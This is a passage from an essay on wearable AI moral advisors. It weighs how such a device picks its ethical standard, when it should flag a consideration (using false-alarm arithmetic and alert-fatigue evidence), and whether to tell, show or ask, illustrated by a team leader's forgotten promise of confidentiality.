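Volkman and Gabriels see a dilemma in existing proposals. If an assistant works from the user's values, it respects different moral views but can improve the user only a little. If it has particular values built in, users who do not share them must either obey it or carry on as before. Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant is meant to avoid the dilemma by staying neutral, but Volkman and Gabriels object that the real Socrates had a point of view and was no "neutral librarian".

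Volkman and Gabriels propose several "AI mentors", each trained on the texts of one tradition or thinker, such as Epictetus, Confucius or a modern philosopher. The mentors would argue with the user and perhaps with each other, and the user would have the final say. Developers could add one mentor at a time. As evidence that this is feasible, Volkman and Gabriels cite a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which experts on Dennett often mistook for him.

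A Stoic mentor might point out to the team leader that she cannot control her colleagues' impatience but can control whether she keeps her word. A Confucian mentor might ask what a leader owes to a member of her team, and a utilitarian mentor might ask how much the team would gain from knowing the reason. Each raises a consideration that the others might leave out.

Volkman and Gabriels accept the objection that so many voices would make moral decisions harder. They think that people become skilled at difficult questions by engaging with them, and that moral excellence has no shortcuts. This is convincing when someone has an hour to study, but the team leader has a few seconds. To produce one flag, the device would need a rule for combining the mentors' suggestions. Showing everything that any mentor suggested would give her far too much, while showing only what they all suggested would leave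 out the unusual considerations that were the reason for having several mentors. She could instead talk to the mentors before the call and use what she learns, including from their disagreements, to write her own list.

### A standard set by the maker

The simplest procedure is for the maker to decide, with or without outside experts. Giubilini and Savulescu include a limited version of this in their advisor. A panel of moral experts would install basic "moral filters" so that the advisor never recommends, for example, killing or stealing. Users could pursue their own values within these limits. Experts could also prepare complete versions of the advisor for people who know which tradition they want to follow but not what it requires in each case. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic could choose a Catholic advisor.

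In a device that makes no recommendations, the counterpart to a filter that blocks certain recommendations would be a minimum list of ethical considerations that the wearer cannot switch off, such as danger to life or discrimination. John's device would then flag the officer's abuse as a wrong to the victim whatever weights he had entered, although he might still dismiss the flag. In the team leader's case, the maker might include health information on the list, and the lens would display, "This is private medical information." If her employer supplied the glasses, the same flag might refer to company policy, and the lens might not display her promise.

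The objection is that experts have no agreed basis for choosing the list. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and that a rule against all violence could clash with the need to stop an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that exceptions to such basic rules are rare, and that liberal societies already enforce mutual respect, tolerance and the protection of life without first settling the philosophical questions. Liu and colleagues answer that values conflict every day. Here too, pointing out a consideration is easier to defend than recommending an action, because a device can point out that an act is violent without implying that violence is never justified.

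Agreement is easier within a profession. Liu and colleagues think an advisor for doctors is more realistic than a general one, because medical ethics in Western countries already works with four principles (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and hospitals have ethicists who could help design it. Even in medicine, the choice of standard matters. Giubilini and Savulescu had cited IBM's Watson, a system that helped doctors with diagnosis and treatment, as a model for their advisor. According to Liu and colleagues, Watson evaluated treatments only by how long patients would survive free of disease, so it could not account for anything else a patient cared about.

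Makers also have their own interests. Liu and colleagues expected that only governments and large companies could afford to build a general advisor. They warned that companies might design it to hold people's attention, as social media does, and that a state might use it to enforce approved opinions. Others can now build one using smaller models that have since become able to run on personal computers, but these builders would still inherit the choices of whoever trained the model.

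### Why no selection is neutral

Makers still have influence when the standard comes from somewhere else. They write the list of values that the user weights, decide how iSAGE turns a calendar into priorities, and pick the traditions that get a mentor. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that users can fully personalise such an assistant only if they design all of it themselves. The format also has an influence, because the order in which people read considerations affects how they reason about them. Users cannot trace all these choices, and O'Neill and colleagues doubt that users could ever adequately confirm that an assistant serves their own values.

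A maker could test whether a device's flags favour one answer, much as MoReBench tested its criteria, but a device might pass because it left out equally important considerations on both sides. On the team leader's call, it could omit both the promise and the team's need to plan, and mention only that her colleagues would like an answer and that he would rather she did not give one. These flags would favour neither side, but they would reduce the decision to a clash of preferences.

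O'Neill and colleagues also distinguish between helping people make decisions that fit their own core values and helping them make morally better decisions. For someone whose values are roughly sound, the first usually leads to the second. For John, the first would make matters worse, and no standard that he fully controls would prevent this. A maker who ensures that he gets some flags he has not chosen therefore has to defend that choice on moral grounds, not by pointing to his settings.

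## When the device should speak and when it should stay silent

After a device correctly identifies the promise, it still has to determine whether a reminder is worth the interruption. It can only estimate how likely the team leader is to have forgotten, so it will sometimes interrupt her unnecessarily and sometimes stay silent when she needed the reminder.

### A threshold for speaking

Let *p* be the probability that the wearer has overlooked something that matters, *b* the benefit of a flag if she has, and *c* the cost of a flag if she has not. Silence counts as zero. On average a flag then gains *p·b* and loses (1 − *p*)·*c*, so the device should flag when

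*p·b* > (1 − *p*)·*c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If the benefit of keeping the promise is nine times the harm of a needless interruption, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. If somebody's life may be in danger and the benefit is 999 times the harm, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. No single level of confidence therefore suits every flag. The harm also varies with the moment, since a message is a bigger nuisance in the middle of a sentence than in an empty corridor.

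The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, which has to come from the last step of recognition, the only step still untested. A device that estimates *p* at 30% when the true figure is 10% will speak too often, even if *b* and *c* are well chosen.

Those two numbers are moral judgments, even though they look like engineering settings. Most of the benefit of the team leader's flag goes to her absent colleague, while she bears the inconvenience. Somebody has to decide how much inconvenience to her his privacy is worth. People who think a promise binds regardless of its consequences will set *b* high even if he would never find out, while others will set it according to the harm he would suffer.

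It is also unclear what counts as a benefit. Suppose she reads the flag, thinks about the promise and still gives the reason, because she judges that the team's need is greater. The flag was useful if deciding with the promise in mind has value in itself, but not if only a change in conduct counts. Counting only changes in conduct would also lead a device that learns from its results to reserve its flags for people who tend to comply, which is an odd standard for a device meant to leave the decision to its wearer.

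Whoever sets the numbers can set them badly. John, the prejudiced bystander in Klincewicz's example, could assign almost no benefit to a warning about a wrong done to a Chinese person, and the device would then never alert him to one. A maker is tempted to keep the device too quiet, because customers return a product that interrupts them needlessly, while the company loses no money when a wearer breaks a stranger's confidence.

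### How often the flags would be right

Most of what people do in a day involves no overlooked moral feature, which limits how much the wearer can trust the device's flags. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the wearer goes through 200 situations a day and overlooks a moral feature in 4 of them. Suppose also that the device catches 90% of those 4 and raises a false alarm in either 5% or 1% of the other 196.

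| | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per day | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| False alarms per day | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 65% |

Even with an error rate of 5%, nearly three out of four flags would be needless. Such a device does more good than harm on average only if the benefit of a correct flag is more than about 2.7 times the harm of a needless one (9.8/3.6 ≈ 2.7).

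If the device caught all 4 features, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 27% to 29%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more, but a device usually does that by requiring stronger evidence, which also makes it miss more features. Suppose that lowering the false alarm rate to 1% also lowered the catch rate from 90% to 60%. The wearer would get 1.2 fewer correct flags and about 7.8 fewer false alarms a day, which is an improvement unless missing a correct flag is worse than getting about 6.5 false alarms.

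The same device would also work less well for a more attentive person. Someone who overlooks only one feature a day would get 0.9 correct flags and about 10 false alarms, so 8% of the flags would be correct. Conscientious people may be the most likely to want such a device, but they would have the least use for its flags.

The device's silence would be more reliable than its speech. In the first version of the example, it says nothing in about 187 situations, and on average only 0.4 of a situation among these contains an overlooked feature. But this holds only while the wearer keeps looking for such features herself. If she starts to treat silence as permission, she will overlook more than 4 features a day, and the device will miss a tenth of the additional ones too.

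### What frequent alerts do to attention

A false alarm can also make people ignore later flags. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and doctors override many of the warnings, often because they don't apply to the patient. After enough irrelevant warnings, people tend to dismiss even the important ones unread, a problem hospital staff call alert fatigue.

A doctor who overrides an alert may be fatigued or may be correctly rejecting a false alarm. With moral flags, these two cases would be even harder to tell apart. Neither the device nor a colleague watching the team leader give the reason could distinguish ignoring the flag from weighing it and disagreeing.

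The threshold leaves fatigue out because it treats each flag separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team leader reads every flag when 5 or 6 arrive in a day but only half of them when 13 arrive. She would then read 1.8 correct flags a day with the 5% false-alarm rate and all 3.6 with the 1% rate, although both versions detect the same features. The cost *c* should therefore include the attention that a needless flag takes from later ones.

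People will nevertheless accept many messages in some circumstances. For *AiGet*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) built smart glasses that offer unprompted facts about the wearer's surroundings, such as the history of two concrete slabs from the Berlin Wall on a university campus. Eighteen people wore them while strolling, shopping or visiting a museum, and six of them continued for further sessions, 40 in all. In an average session of 43 minutes, the glasses gave 54.2 items, more than one a minute. Wearers cancelled about 4% of them and rated the distraction at 2.2 out of 7.

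This study is the closest evidence here on a worn device that speaks unasked, but it favoured such a device in several ways. Cai and colleagues chose activities that demand little concentration, and the wearers were university students and staff, accompanied by an experimenter. A needless fact about a snack is also easier to forgive than a needless moral flag, which can suggest that the wearer was about to do something wrong. Earlier in the study, participants said they would probably switch such an assistant off when deep in thought, a state that their eye movements alone would not reveal.

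AiGet decides when to stay silent by having a language model score each item 0 or 1 for novelty, fit with the wearer's interests, usefulness and unexpectedness. The glasses present an item only if novelty × (fit + usefulness + unexpectedness) is at least 2. This works for trivia, but it would suppress some of the most useful moral flags. The team leader already knows about her promise, so a reminder of it would score 0 for novelty and therefore 0 overall. A moral advisor has to estimate whether the wearer is thinking of something at the moment, which is harder than estimating whether she has ever known it.

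### Whether reminders change conduct

If moral reminders did not change what people do, a correct flag would do little good and the device should seldom speak. For some years, one experiment seemed to show that reminders make a large difference. Mazar, Amir and Ariely argued in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008) that people cheat a little while still thinking of themselves as honest, partly because they are not thinking about their own moral standards. If so, reminding them of those standards should reduce cheating.

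To test this, they had 229 people write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then had a few minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, and two participants drawn at random would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Half the participants kept their worksheet and handed in only a total, so they could lie. In this half, people who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. In the other half, who could not cheat, the averages were 3.06 and 3.12, respectively. The reminder appeared to have eliminated cheating.

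Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) did not replicate this result in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, which repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories using a protocol the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. Those who had recalled the Commandments claimed on average 0.11 more grids than those who had recalled books, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. None of the 19 laboratories found a statistically significant reduction, and the reminder did not work significantly better where participants were more religious.

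The replication is strong evidence against a large effect of this reminder, but weaker evidence that reminders can't reduce cheating, because there was little cheating even without the reminder. Students who had recalled books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, compared with 1.16 in 2008.

A list of commandments also differs from a flag because it concerns morality in general, and everyone in the experiment already knew that claiming unsolved grids was dishonest. The team leader's flag would remind her of a particular fact she had lost sight of. The replication is therefore evidence against a device that occasionally displays "Remember to be honest", but it is less relevant to one that displays "You promised to keep this private."

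Honesty oaths, in which people promise beforehand to tell the truth, have done somewhat better. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven preregistered online studies with 7,566 participants in Britain, the United States and Mexico. An oath lowered the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88). When participants also had a commitment to a partner, the oath had no clear effect (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.06). The team leader is in a similar position, since the colleagues in front of her want an answer.

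Wording seems to matter as well. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* reports a test of 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing an online tax game. Ten significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 did not. Taking an oath is more demanding than receiving a flag, because people have to commit themselves. But the team leader has already made her commitment, and the flag would only have to remind her of it.

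Effects this modest would raise the threshold considerably. In the earlier case, the benefit of a kept promise was nine times the harm of an interruption. If only one correct flag in five changes what the wearer does, and only changed conduct counts as a benefit, *b* falls from 9*c* to 1.8*c* and the threshold rises from 10% to about 36%. The illustrative device whose flags are right 27% of the time would then do more harm than good.

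### Before, during or after the act

An hour before the call, the glasses could connect the invitation with last week's conversation and display "The reason for his absence is confidential." The team leader would have time to work out what to say. But the device would have to predict that the subject will come up, and it could make similar predictions about everyone else on her team. Most of the resulting reminders would be unnecessary, although each would be only a small distraction because nobody would be waiting for her to speak.

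During the call the device has much better evidence, since somebody has asked the question and she has begun to answer, but it has almost no time to respond. AiGet needed 8 to 12 seconds to produce an item, by which point she would have finished her sentence. Newer models may be faster, but the device would still have to hear enough of the sentence to predict whether she is about to give the reason. Waiting longer makes that prediction more reliable but leaves less time to speak before she finishes.

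After the call, the device can determine whether she gave the reason. If she did, it can no longer prevent that, but it can help her repair the damage. She could tell her colleague what happened, for example, or ask the others to keep it to themselves. She can also think about why she forgot the promise. The philosopher Donald Schön described skilled practitioners as reflecting both during an action and after it. In the AiGet study, one participant similarly suggested a mode for catching up later on what the glasses had held back. Another found questions that needed real thought too much while shopping and preferred to review them afterwards.

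Few designers have built systems for this kind of looking back. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) reviewed 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 and found that 74 support only momentary use. Only 12 help people go beyond describing an experience, for instance by asking why it happened. Akhtar does not count repetitive, self-critical review as reflection. A nightly list of everything the wearer overlooked could easily encourage such review, especially if most of the items were false alarms.

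### Flags the wearer asks for

The device could avoid interruptions altogether by waiting for the wearer to ask. Akhtar's review offers some support for this. He and a second coder scored each system from 0 to 2 on each of seven qualities that he thinks support reflection, such as letting users decide what an experience means. They also recorded who decides when an interaction takes place. The user decides in 41 systems, the system or its designer decides in 51, and both regularly take the initiative in the remaining 42.

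Systems that let the user set the pace had 13.5 times the odds of a higher total score than systems that set the pace themselves (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 37.6). The total excludes control over pace, and the comparison adjusts for design tradition and physical form. If 20% of system-paced designs scored above a given level, about 77% of comparable user-paced designs would.

However, the figure describes the systems' designs, and nobody measured how much their users reflected. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so they are not a representative sample. The two coders initially agreed on who sets the pace in only 62% of cases. Part of the link also comes from the scoring, because notifications and prompts lose points on one of the qualities. Without that quality, the odds ratio is 8.0, which is still large but depends just as much on the coders' judgment.

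Like an ethics app, a device that waits for a request helps only people who have already noticed a question. AiGet's wearers could ask the glasses questions at any time, but they asked 2.3 per session, while the glasses offered 54.2 items unprompted. One wearer said he did not know what to ask. Wearers may have got more from the answers to their own questions, since they could recall a new fact for roughly 30% of those questions and for 13% of the unprompted items, although Cai and colleagues did not set out to compare the two.

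A device can share the initiative with its wearer. In Akhtar's review, systems that did this also had higher odds of a better score than system-paced ones (odds ratio 5.4). A moral advisor could do this by speaking up only when its confidence is fairly high and saving less certain flags for the wearer to open when she likes.

The threshold extends to this arrangement. Suppose a spoken flag has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, while a saved flag has a cost of 0.05 and a benefit of only 1, because it usually comes too late to change the act. The device should then speak when *p* is above about 24%, save the flag when *p* is between about 5% and 24%, and otherwise do nothing. With these invented values, a 10% chance that the team leader has forgotten her promise would justify a note for her to read after the call, but not an interruption.

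## How a consideration is worded: telling, showing and asking

Once the glasses have connected the question about the schedule with the promise, their message could tell the team leader to keep quiet, remind her of last week's conversation or ask her what the team needs to know. The wording, as well as the promise, may affect what she does next.

### Telling and showing

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) starts from an example based on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He could tell Sonja, who would believe him because she trusts him, or he could point to the window and let her look. She learns the same fact either way, but if she later finds out that Rahij is unreliable, she will have a reason to doubt it unless she saw the rain herself.

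Landes and colleagues call the first way of learning deference and the second inspiration. Deference lets people know things they could never check, such as who the last Byzantine emperor was. They think it helps much less with moral questions, partly because it does not give people moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to judge new cases. They therefore distinguish two kinds of artificial moral advisor. An authority machine gives advice for the user to take at face value, while an inspiration machine gives the user something to think about. They class systems that recommend actions based on the user's stated values as authority machines. They class the Socratic assistant and iSAGE, the model trained on a user's own record, as inspiration machines.

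A flag can be hard to classify as telling or showing. "You promised to keep this private" is worded as a statement, but it works like Rahij's pointing finger for the team leader, who made the promise herself and can remember it once she reads the words. The person with the washing machine, by contrast, has to trust the device about the strain on the power grid, although what to do about it is still an open question. Trusting a device about a fact is not in itself moral deference, which means holding or acting on a moral belief because an adviser said so rather than because one sees the reasons.

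The wording can blur this distinction. "You are about to betray him" refers to the same promise but also contains a verdict, which the team leader cannot check by searching her memory. A device that only flags considerations would have to avoid verbs like "betray", even though they are often the shortest way to say what is at stake.

Another advantage of inspiration, according to Landes and colleagues, is that it works even if the speaker is not serious. In their second example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back to her draft, and she realises she really has made a mistake. Similarly, people could learn from a language model without first settling whether it believes or understands anything. For the glasses, this holds only as long as the wearer can check what they display. If a speech recognition error makes them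 display a promise that was never made, the team leader will search her memory, find nothing and lose a few seconds, whereas a person who has to trust a false report about the power grid cannot catch the error this way.

### When a question works as a command

Phrasing a consideration as a question is not enough to keep a device from giving a verdict. Landes and colleagues show this with the example of a user choosing between steak and a vegan pizza. "Why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?" invites thought, but most people would hear "Are you sure you want to order steak?" as a judgment that steak is the wrong choice.

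A statement can also prompt the user to think. If an advisor says that eating steak is right because it will bring the most pleasure, it spells out a common reason for ordering meat, and the user may wonder whether pleasure is reason enough. Landes and colleagues think the grammar matters less than whether the user treats the message as an answer or as material for a decision. A designer can influence how the user treats the message but can't determine it.

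During the team leader's call, four questions would have quite different effects:

| Question on the lens | What it conveys |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure you want to tell them?" | She should not tell them, for some unstated reason |
| "What does the team need to know in order to plan?" | She may be able to leave the reason out |
| "What did he ask of you last week?" | Something he asked for matters now |
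| "Is there anything to consider before you answer?" | Almost nothing |

The first question puts the same pressure on the team leader as a recommendation would, but without the explanation a recommendation might include. The last is the most neutral, but it is of little use because she has forgotten the promise and has only a second or two to think of it. To remind her, a question has to single out the promise, or at least the conversation in which she made it, so it involves the same choice of what to mention as a flag does. The third question comes closest to pointing at the window because it directs her to a memory and lets her find the promise there, but this takes longer than reading a flag.

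Questions can also hide mistakes. Suppose the device has misheard and asks the wearer, "Why are you breaking your promise?" The question presupposes that she made one. If the lens had displayed "You promised to keep this private", the claim would have been explicit and she could have rejected it. The question instead prompts her to defend herself, and under pressure she may not notice that she never made the promise.

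### The Socratic assistant

The fullest proposal for an advisor that asks comes from Lara and Deckers. Their assistant starts without a stored list of values, whether the user's or the designer's. The user first proposes an answer to a moral problem, the assistant then examines the answer, and the user has the final word. Lara and Deckers compare it to Socrates, who described himself as a midwife helping others give birth to their own knowledge. They give the assistant six functions, which might lead to questions like these for the team leader:

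| Function | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Provide empirical support | "What makes you think the team can't plan without the reason?" |
| Improve conceptual clarity | "What do you mean by being open with your team?" |
| Check the logic of an argument | "You said last month that managers should keep medical news private. What is different here?" |
| Test ethical plausibility | "Most people would leave this for him to disclose. Why do you see it differently?" |
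| Point out personal limitations | "You have been on calls for four hours. Can this wait until tomorrow?" |
| Advise on carrying out a decision | "Would it help to begin with the date of his return?" |

The assistant's fourth function is to tell users when a judgment differs markedly from common sense or the law. Lara and Deckers include it because they worry that pure logic can lead to absurd conclusions. The assistant should prompt users to think harder before rejecting the common view, without favouring that view.

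Suppose the team leader says, the evening before the call, that she will explain her colleague's absence if anyone asks, because a leader should be open. The assistant asks what openness requires, and she answers that people should know whatever affects their work. It asks whether the reason for his absence affects their work, or only its length. She says that only the length does, but the others may feel she is hiding something. When the assistant asks how her colleague would see it, she remembers that he told her the reason in confidence. She decides to give the date of his return and say openly that the reason is private.

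The assistant recommended nothing, but its question about the length of the absence strongly influenced her decision. If it had asked whether the team would still trust her if they later found out that she had known the reason, she might have reached the opposite conclusion. An assistant can steer people by choosing which questions to ask, even if every question is fair.

Lara and Deckers list 14 sample questions, and half of them are partly statements by the standard of the steak example. These begin with "Do you know" or "Are you aware", followed by a claim, such as that two of the user's assertions contradict each other or that a value is not a common one. They contain verdicts on the user's reasoning rather than on the action. The user can easily check some of these, for instance by comparing two statements that supposedly conflict. But if the assistant tells her that her view has no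 scientific basis, she will usually have to take its word for it.

Most of the other questions prompt her to explain or defend reasons she has already given. Only one, "What about this other reason?", clearly introduces a consideration she has not mentioned, and it serves the same purpose as a flag. Like the ethics apps, the Socratic assistant is therefore most useful to someone who has already noticed a moral problem.

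### Dialogue and virtual reality

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the idea under the name SocrAI. He argues that an advisor improves people morally only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves. The user has to defend her position in a dialogue, and with practice she should eventually be able to examine her decisions without help. Lara supports this prediction about learning with philosophical argument rather than a trial.

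Lara wants SocrAI to be neutral between moral views and to require only that people's judgments be consistent, clear in their concepts and faithful to the facts. He thinks many widely held moral positions would fail this standard. He would also give the assistant no human or animal form and would not let it imitate emotions, to keep it from influencing users through their feelings. Users might find it cold, but he expects them to get used to it, as they did to shopping online.

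Lara's main addition to the earlier proposal is virtual reality, which would let users experience a situation from the position of someone else involved in it. He distinguishes compassionate empathy, which includes a wish to relieve the other person's suffering, from cognitive empathy, which is only the ability to work out what that person thinks and feels. He wants the assistant to train cognitive empathy because he thinks it favours no particular values.

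For the team leader, this could mean rehearsing the call from her colleague's position and hearing her own voice announce his treatment to everyone. This would show her the consideration more directly than any sentence on a lens could. But it would not be neutral, because the same software could have put her in the position of the person who has to take over his work without knowing for how long. Whoever chooses the viewpoint also chooses which consideration she will find most vivid, and showing her both viewpoints takes twice as long.

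It is also unclear how much of the experience would remain if the designer kept emotion out of it. The recall coordinator at Ford had the facts and may have lacked only an emotional response to them. Lara expects users who take another person's position to be more inclined to act on what they learn. That seems plausible, but the reason may be that the experience moves them, and he wants the assistant to avoid that kind of influence.

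### Experiments with explanations and questions

Researchers have tested parts of these ideas, mostly on non-moral problems. One early test used a proof-of-concept wearable device, described in *Wearable Reasoner* (Danry, 2020), that detects whether a spoken argument comes with supporting evidence. According to *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, an article on the technology site Hackster, the device's classifier was right 90.5% of the time on average, and the device had two feedback modes. One told the wearer only whether a claim was supported, while the other also repeated a sample of any evidence given.

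MIT Media Lab's project page, *Wearable Reasoner*, describes a comparison of the two modes. Participants heard arguments about divisive social issues and rated how far they agreed, how reasonable each argument was and how willing they would be to donate to an organisation that backed the claim. With the fuller feedback, they rated claims with evidence as significantly more reasonable than claims without it, and agreed with them more. In interviews, participants said they were glad to have a second opinion.

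The comparison resembles the one between telling and showing, since the wearer has to take a bare label on trust but can judge a sample of the evidence for herself. The result favours showing, with important qualifications. The device detected whether a speaker offered evidence, not whether the evidence was true or relevant, so a speaker who cited an invented statistic would have benefited too. In the fuller mode, people also heard part of the evidence twice, which may have made it more convincing. And greater agreement is an improvement only if the claims deserve it. If the team leader's glasses indicated that a colleague had given a reason for his question, she might become more willing to answer it, even though his reason did not outweigh her promise.

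Three years later, some of the same researchers compared explanations with questions in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023). They asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some received no feedback, some an AI system's explanation, and some the relevant information phrased as a question. In an invented example, someone argues that because everyone on the team shares their dates of absence, everyone should share the reasons too. The AI system could explain that the conclusion does not follow because dates and reasons are different things, or it could ask, "If people share when they are away, does it follow that they must share why?"

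People were significantly better at recognising flawed statements when given the questions than when given explanations or no feedback. According to an MIT Media Lab page on the project, there were 210 participants, and the questions also made people more interested in checking other sources. This is good evidence that turning an explanation into a question can help, especially as the explanations came from a system that was always correct and so should have been hard to beat. But no real device is always correct, and the experiment doesn't show what a misleading question would do. The questions could also lead people towards a right answer about logical validity, whereas whether the promise outweighs the team's needs doesn't have a right answer of that kind.

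Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, suggests one reason why explanations may help less than designers expect. Many systems "recommend and defend", giving an answer and then explaining how they reached it. The explanation is about the system's decision, but the user needs help with her own. Koon prefers "pre-conclusive" tools, which help people organise evidence, test ideas or compare options and leave the conclusion to them. A flag fits this description well, whether or not it is worded as a question.

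But questions without any information may not be enough. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) had 80 people consider for at least five minutes whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote down their thoughts in an empty text box. The others exchanged at least ten messages with a chatbot that only asked questions, only gave advice, or did both. Raters who did not know each person's group then counted the reasons and strategies in each text or conversation.

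The average was 2.7 reasons, and the group whose chatbot combined questions with advice had significantly more than each of the others. Some of these reasons may have come from the chatbot. That can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot that only gave advice also supplied plenty of reasons, yet its users had fewer than the group that got both. Some people in the group with questions alone said that the questions were hard to answer or led nowhere, and 8 of 20 in the group with advice alone complained that the messages were too long and overloaded. The groups did not differ in how deeply people thought they had reflected, so users' own impressions may be a poor guide to which design works.

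A career choice resembles the team leader's decision more than a logic problem does, because the answer depends on what the person values. If the finding carries over, the best wording would combine a description with a question, such as "He told you this in confidence. What does the team need to know?" However, Park and colleagues counted reasons, and a person can list many reasons and still overlook the most important one. Their participants also had at least five minutes.

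Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, tried using questions with professionals. Their prototype predicts how well three treatments for chronic low back pain will work for a patient and shows questions beside the predictions. One asks whether the prediction has changed the clinician's initial judgment and, if so, why. Another asks when and where on the spine the patient had earlier surgery, and also flags that such surgery makes a further operation less effective.

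The researchers interviewed six spine specialists, who generally did not expect the questions to help them much. They already considered some of the factors routinely and thought others unimportant. But they thought the questions might serve as reminders late in the day, when concentration drops, and might help less experienced colleagues. Fischer and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a good question fits the context, raises something outside the person's standard reasoning, can be answered and acted on, comes at the right time and does not demand too much.

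These are the opinions of six people, and nobody measured whether the questions improved their decisions. Still, the second requirement would also apply to a moral advisor, because a question about something the wearer has already considered is a kind of false alarm. Fischer and colleagues also had a language model write questions, and a few of these mentioned things that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels, so a model can make things up even when it asks instead of tells.

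### Time, irritation and standing

A spoken flag takes less of the wearer's time than a question. At about 150 words a minute, the glasses would need 2.4 seconds to say "You promised to keep this private" and 4.4 seconds to ask "What does the team need to know in order to plan?" The team leader would then have to think of an answer to the question while her colleagues waited for her to speak. Lara acknowledged that conversation with the virtual assistants of 2021 was slow and sometimes ineffective. Language models have since made it much more fluent, but people still need just as long to think. A full Socratic dialogue should therefore take place before or after the call, with at most one question during it.

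Even with enough time, people may not enjoy the questions. Lara notes that in Plato's early dialogues Socrates often makes the people he questions tense and hostile. Lara hopes people will react better if the assistant, like the midwife, claims no moral expertise and clearly serves the user's own thinking. But he admits that it will often confuse people and make them give up views they held, and that only those who see value in an examined life are likely to persist. This leaves out many of the people who could benefit most, such as John, the prejudiced bystander in an earlier example, who would probably soon take the glasses off.

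Users' habits also work against questions. Park and colleagues also built a chatbot that helps students think about research careers, and recorded 223 conversations with it. Most users began by expecting direct answers, and those who kept expecting them were only about half as engaged as those who took up the chatbot's questions. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends placing questions next to AI output to encourage critical thinking. It also warns that measures against overreliance on AI can backfire, and advises designers to test them with users. A wearer who tires of questions could ask an ordinary chatbot what to do.

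The last difficulty is that people take a question seriously only if they think the source is worth listening to. Landes and colleagues return to Sonja, who has unknowingly made a mistake in her analysis. When Rahij asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, she laughs because he always says that. Then Billy, a colleague trained in statistics, asks the same question in the same words, and she has good reason to check. An advisor without standing would be dismissed as Rahij is, but one with too much would become an authority, and its users would stop examining what it says. Landes and colleagues think a good advisor has to avoid both extremes, and they regard this as a major design problem.

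Lara is more optimistic about standing. He thinks people would trust a machine more readily than a human teacher because they believe machines lack many human weaknesses. However, that belief could easily lead people to treat an assistant as an authority. More usefully, he suggests that users should be able to pause the dialogue at any time and ask where the assistant's information comes from. A flag can include its source from the start, for example "Last Thursday he asked you to keep this private." The team leader then has a reason to take the flag seriously even if she doesn't trust the device, because she can remember the request herself.

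A source helps less with questions of principle. If the assistant asks the wearer why a promise should count for more than the team's work, she has no conversation to recall and will engage only if the question seems worth her time. After many false alarms, she is likely to treat even a good question the way Sonja treats Rahij's joke.

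## Where advising turns into deciding for a person

A wearer who trusts the glasses completely may stop weighing considerations herself, even if they never recommend an action. To tell when this has happened, we need an account of how following an instruction differs from taking advice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers one. His paper *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's.

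### Adding a reason and replacing the weighing

On the simplest view, advice gives a person one more reason to weigh. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, explains that for Raz a directive from a legitimate authority, such as a law or an order, instead replaces some of a person's other reasons and is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons". Craig, in *Raz and His Critics*, writes that the reason a directive gives counts in favour of an action, as any reason does, and also excludes certain other reasons from the decision, so that they are not weighed at all.

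Suppose the team leader has three things in mind when somebody asks about the schedule, and we give each an invented weight. The team's need to plan counts 3 and fairness to whoever takes over the work counts 2 in favour of giving the reason, while her colleague's privacy counts 2 against. She has forgotten the promise, which would count 4 against.

| Message she receives | Effect on her weighing | Total for giving the reason |
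|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 − 2 | +3 |
| A friend's opinion that she should keep it private | Adds −1 | +2 |
| A flag about the promise | Adds −4 | −1 |
| An instruction from the head of personnel to keep medical reasons private | Adds −1 and removes the 3 and the 2 | −3 |

She keeps quiet after either the flag or the instruction, but after the flag she is still weighing the reasons. If the team's need counted 5 instead of 3, the total would be +1 and she would give the reason. After the instruction, she would keep quiet however great the team's need was. So one way to test whether a device has decided for its wearer is to ask if her decision would still change if the other reasons were stronger.

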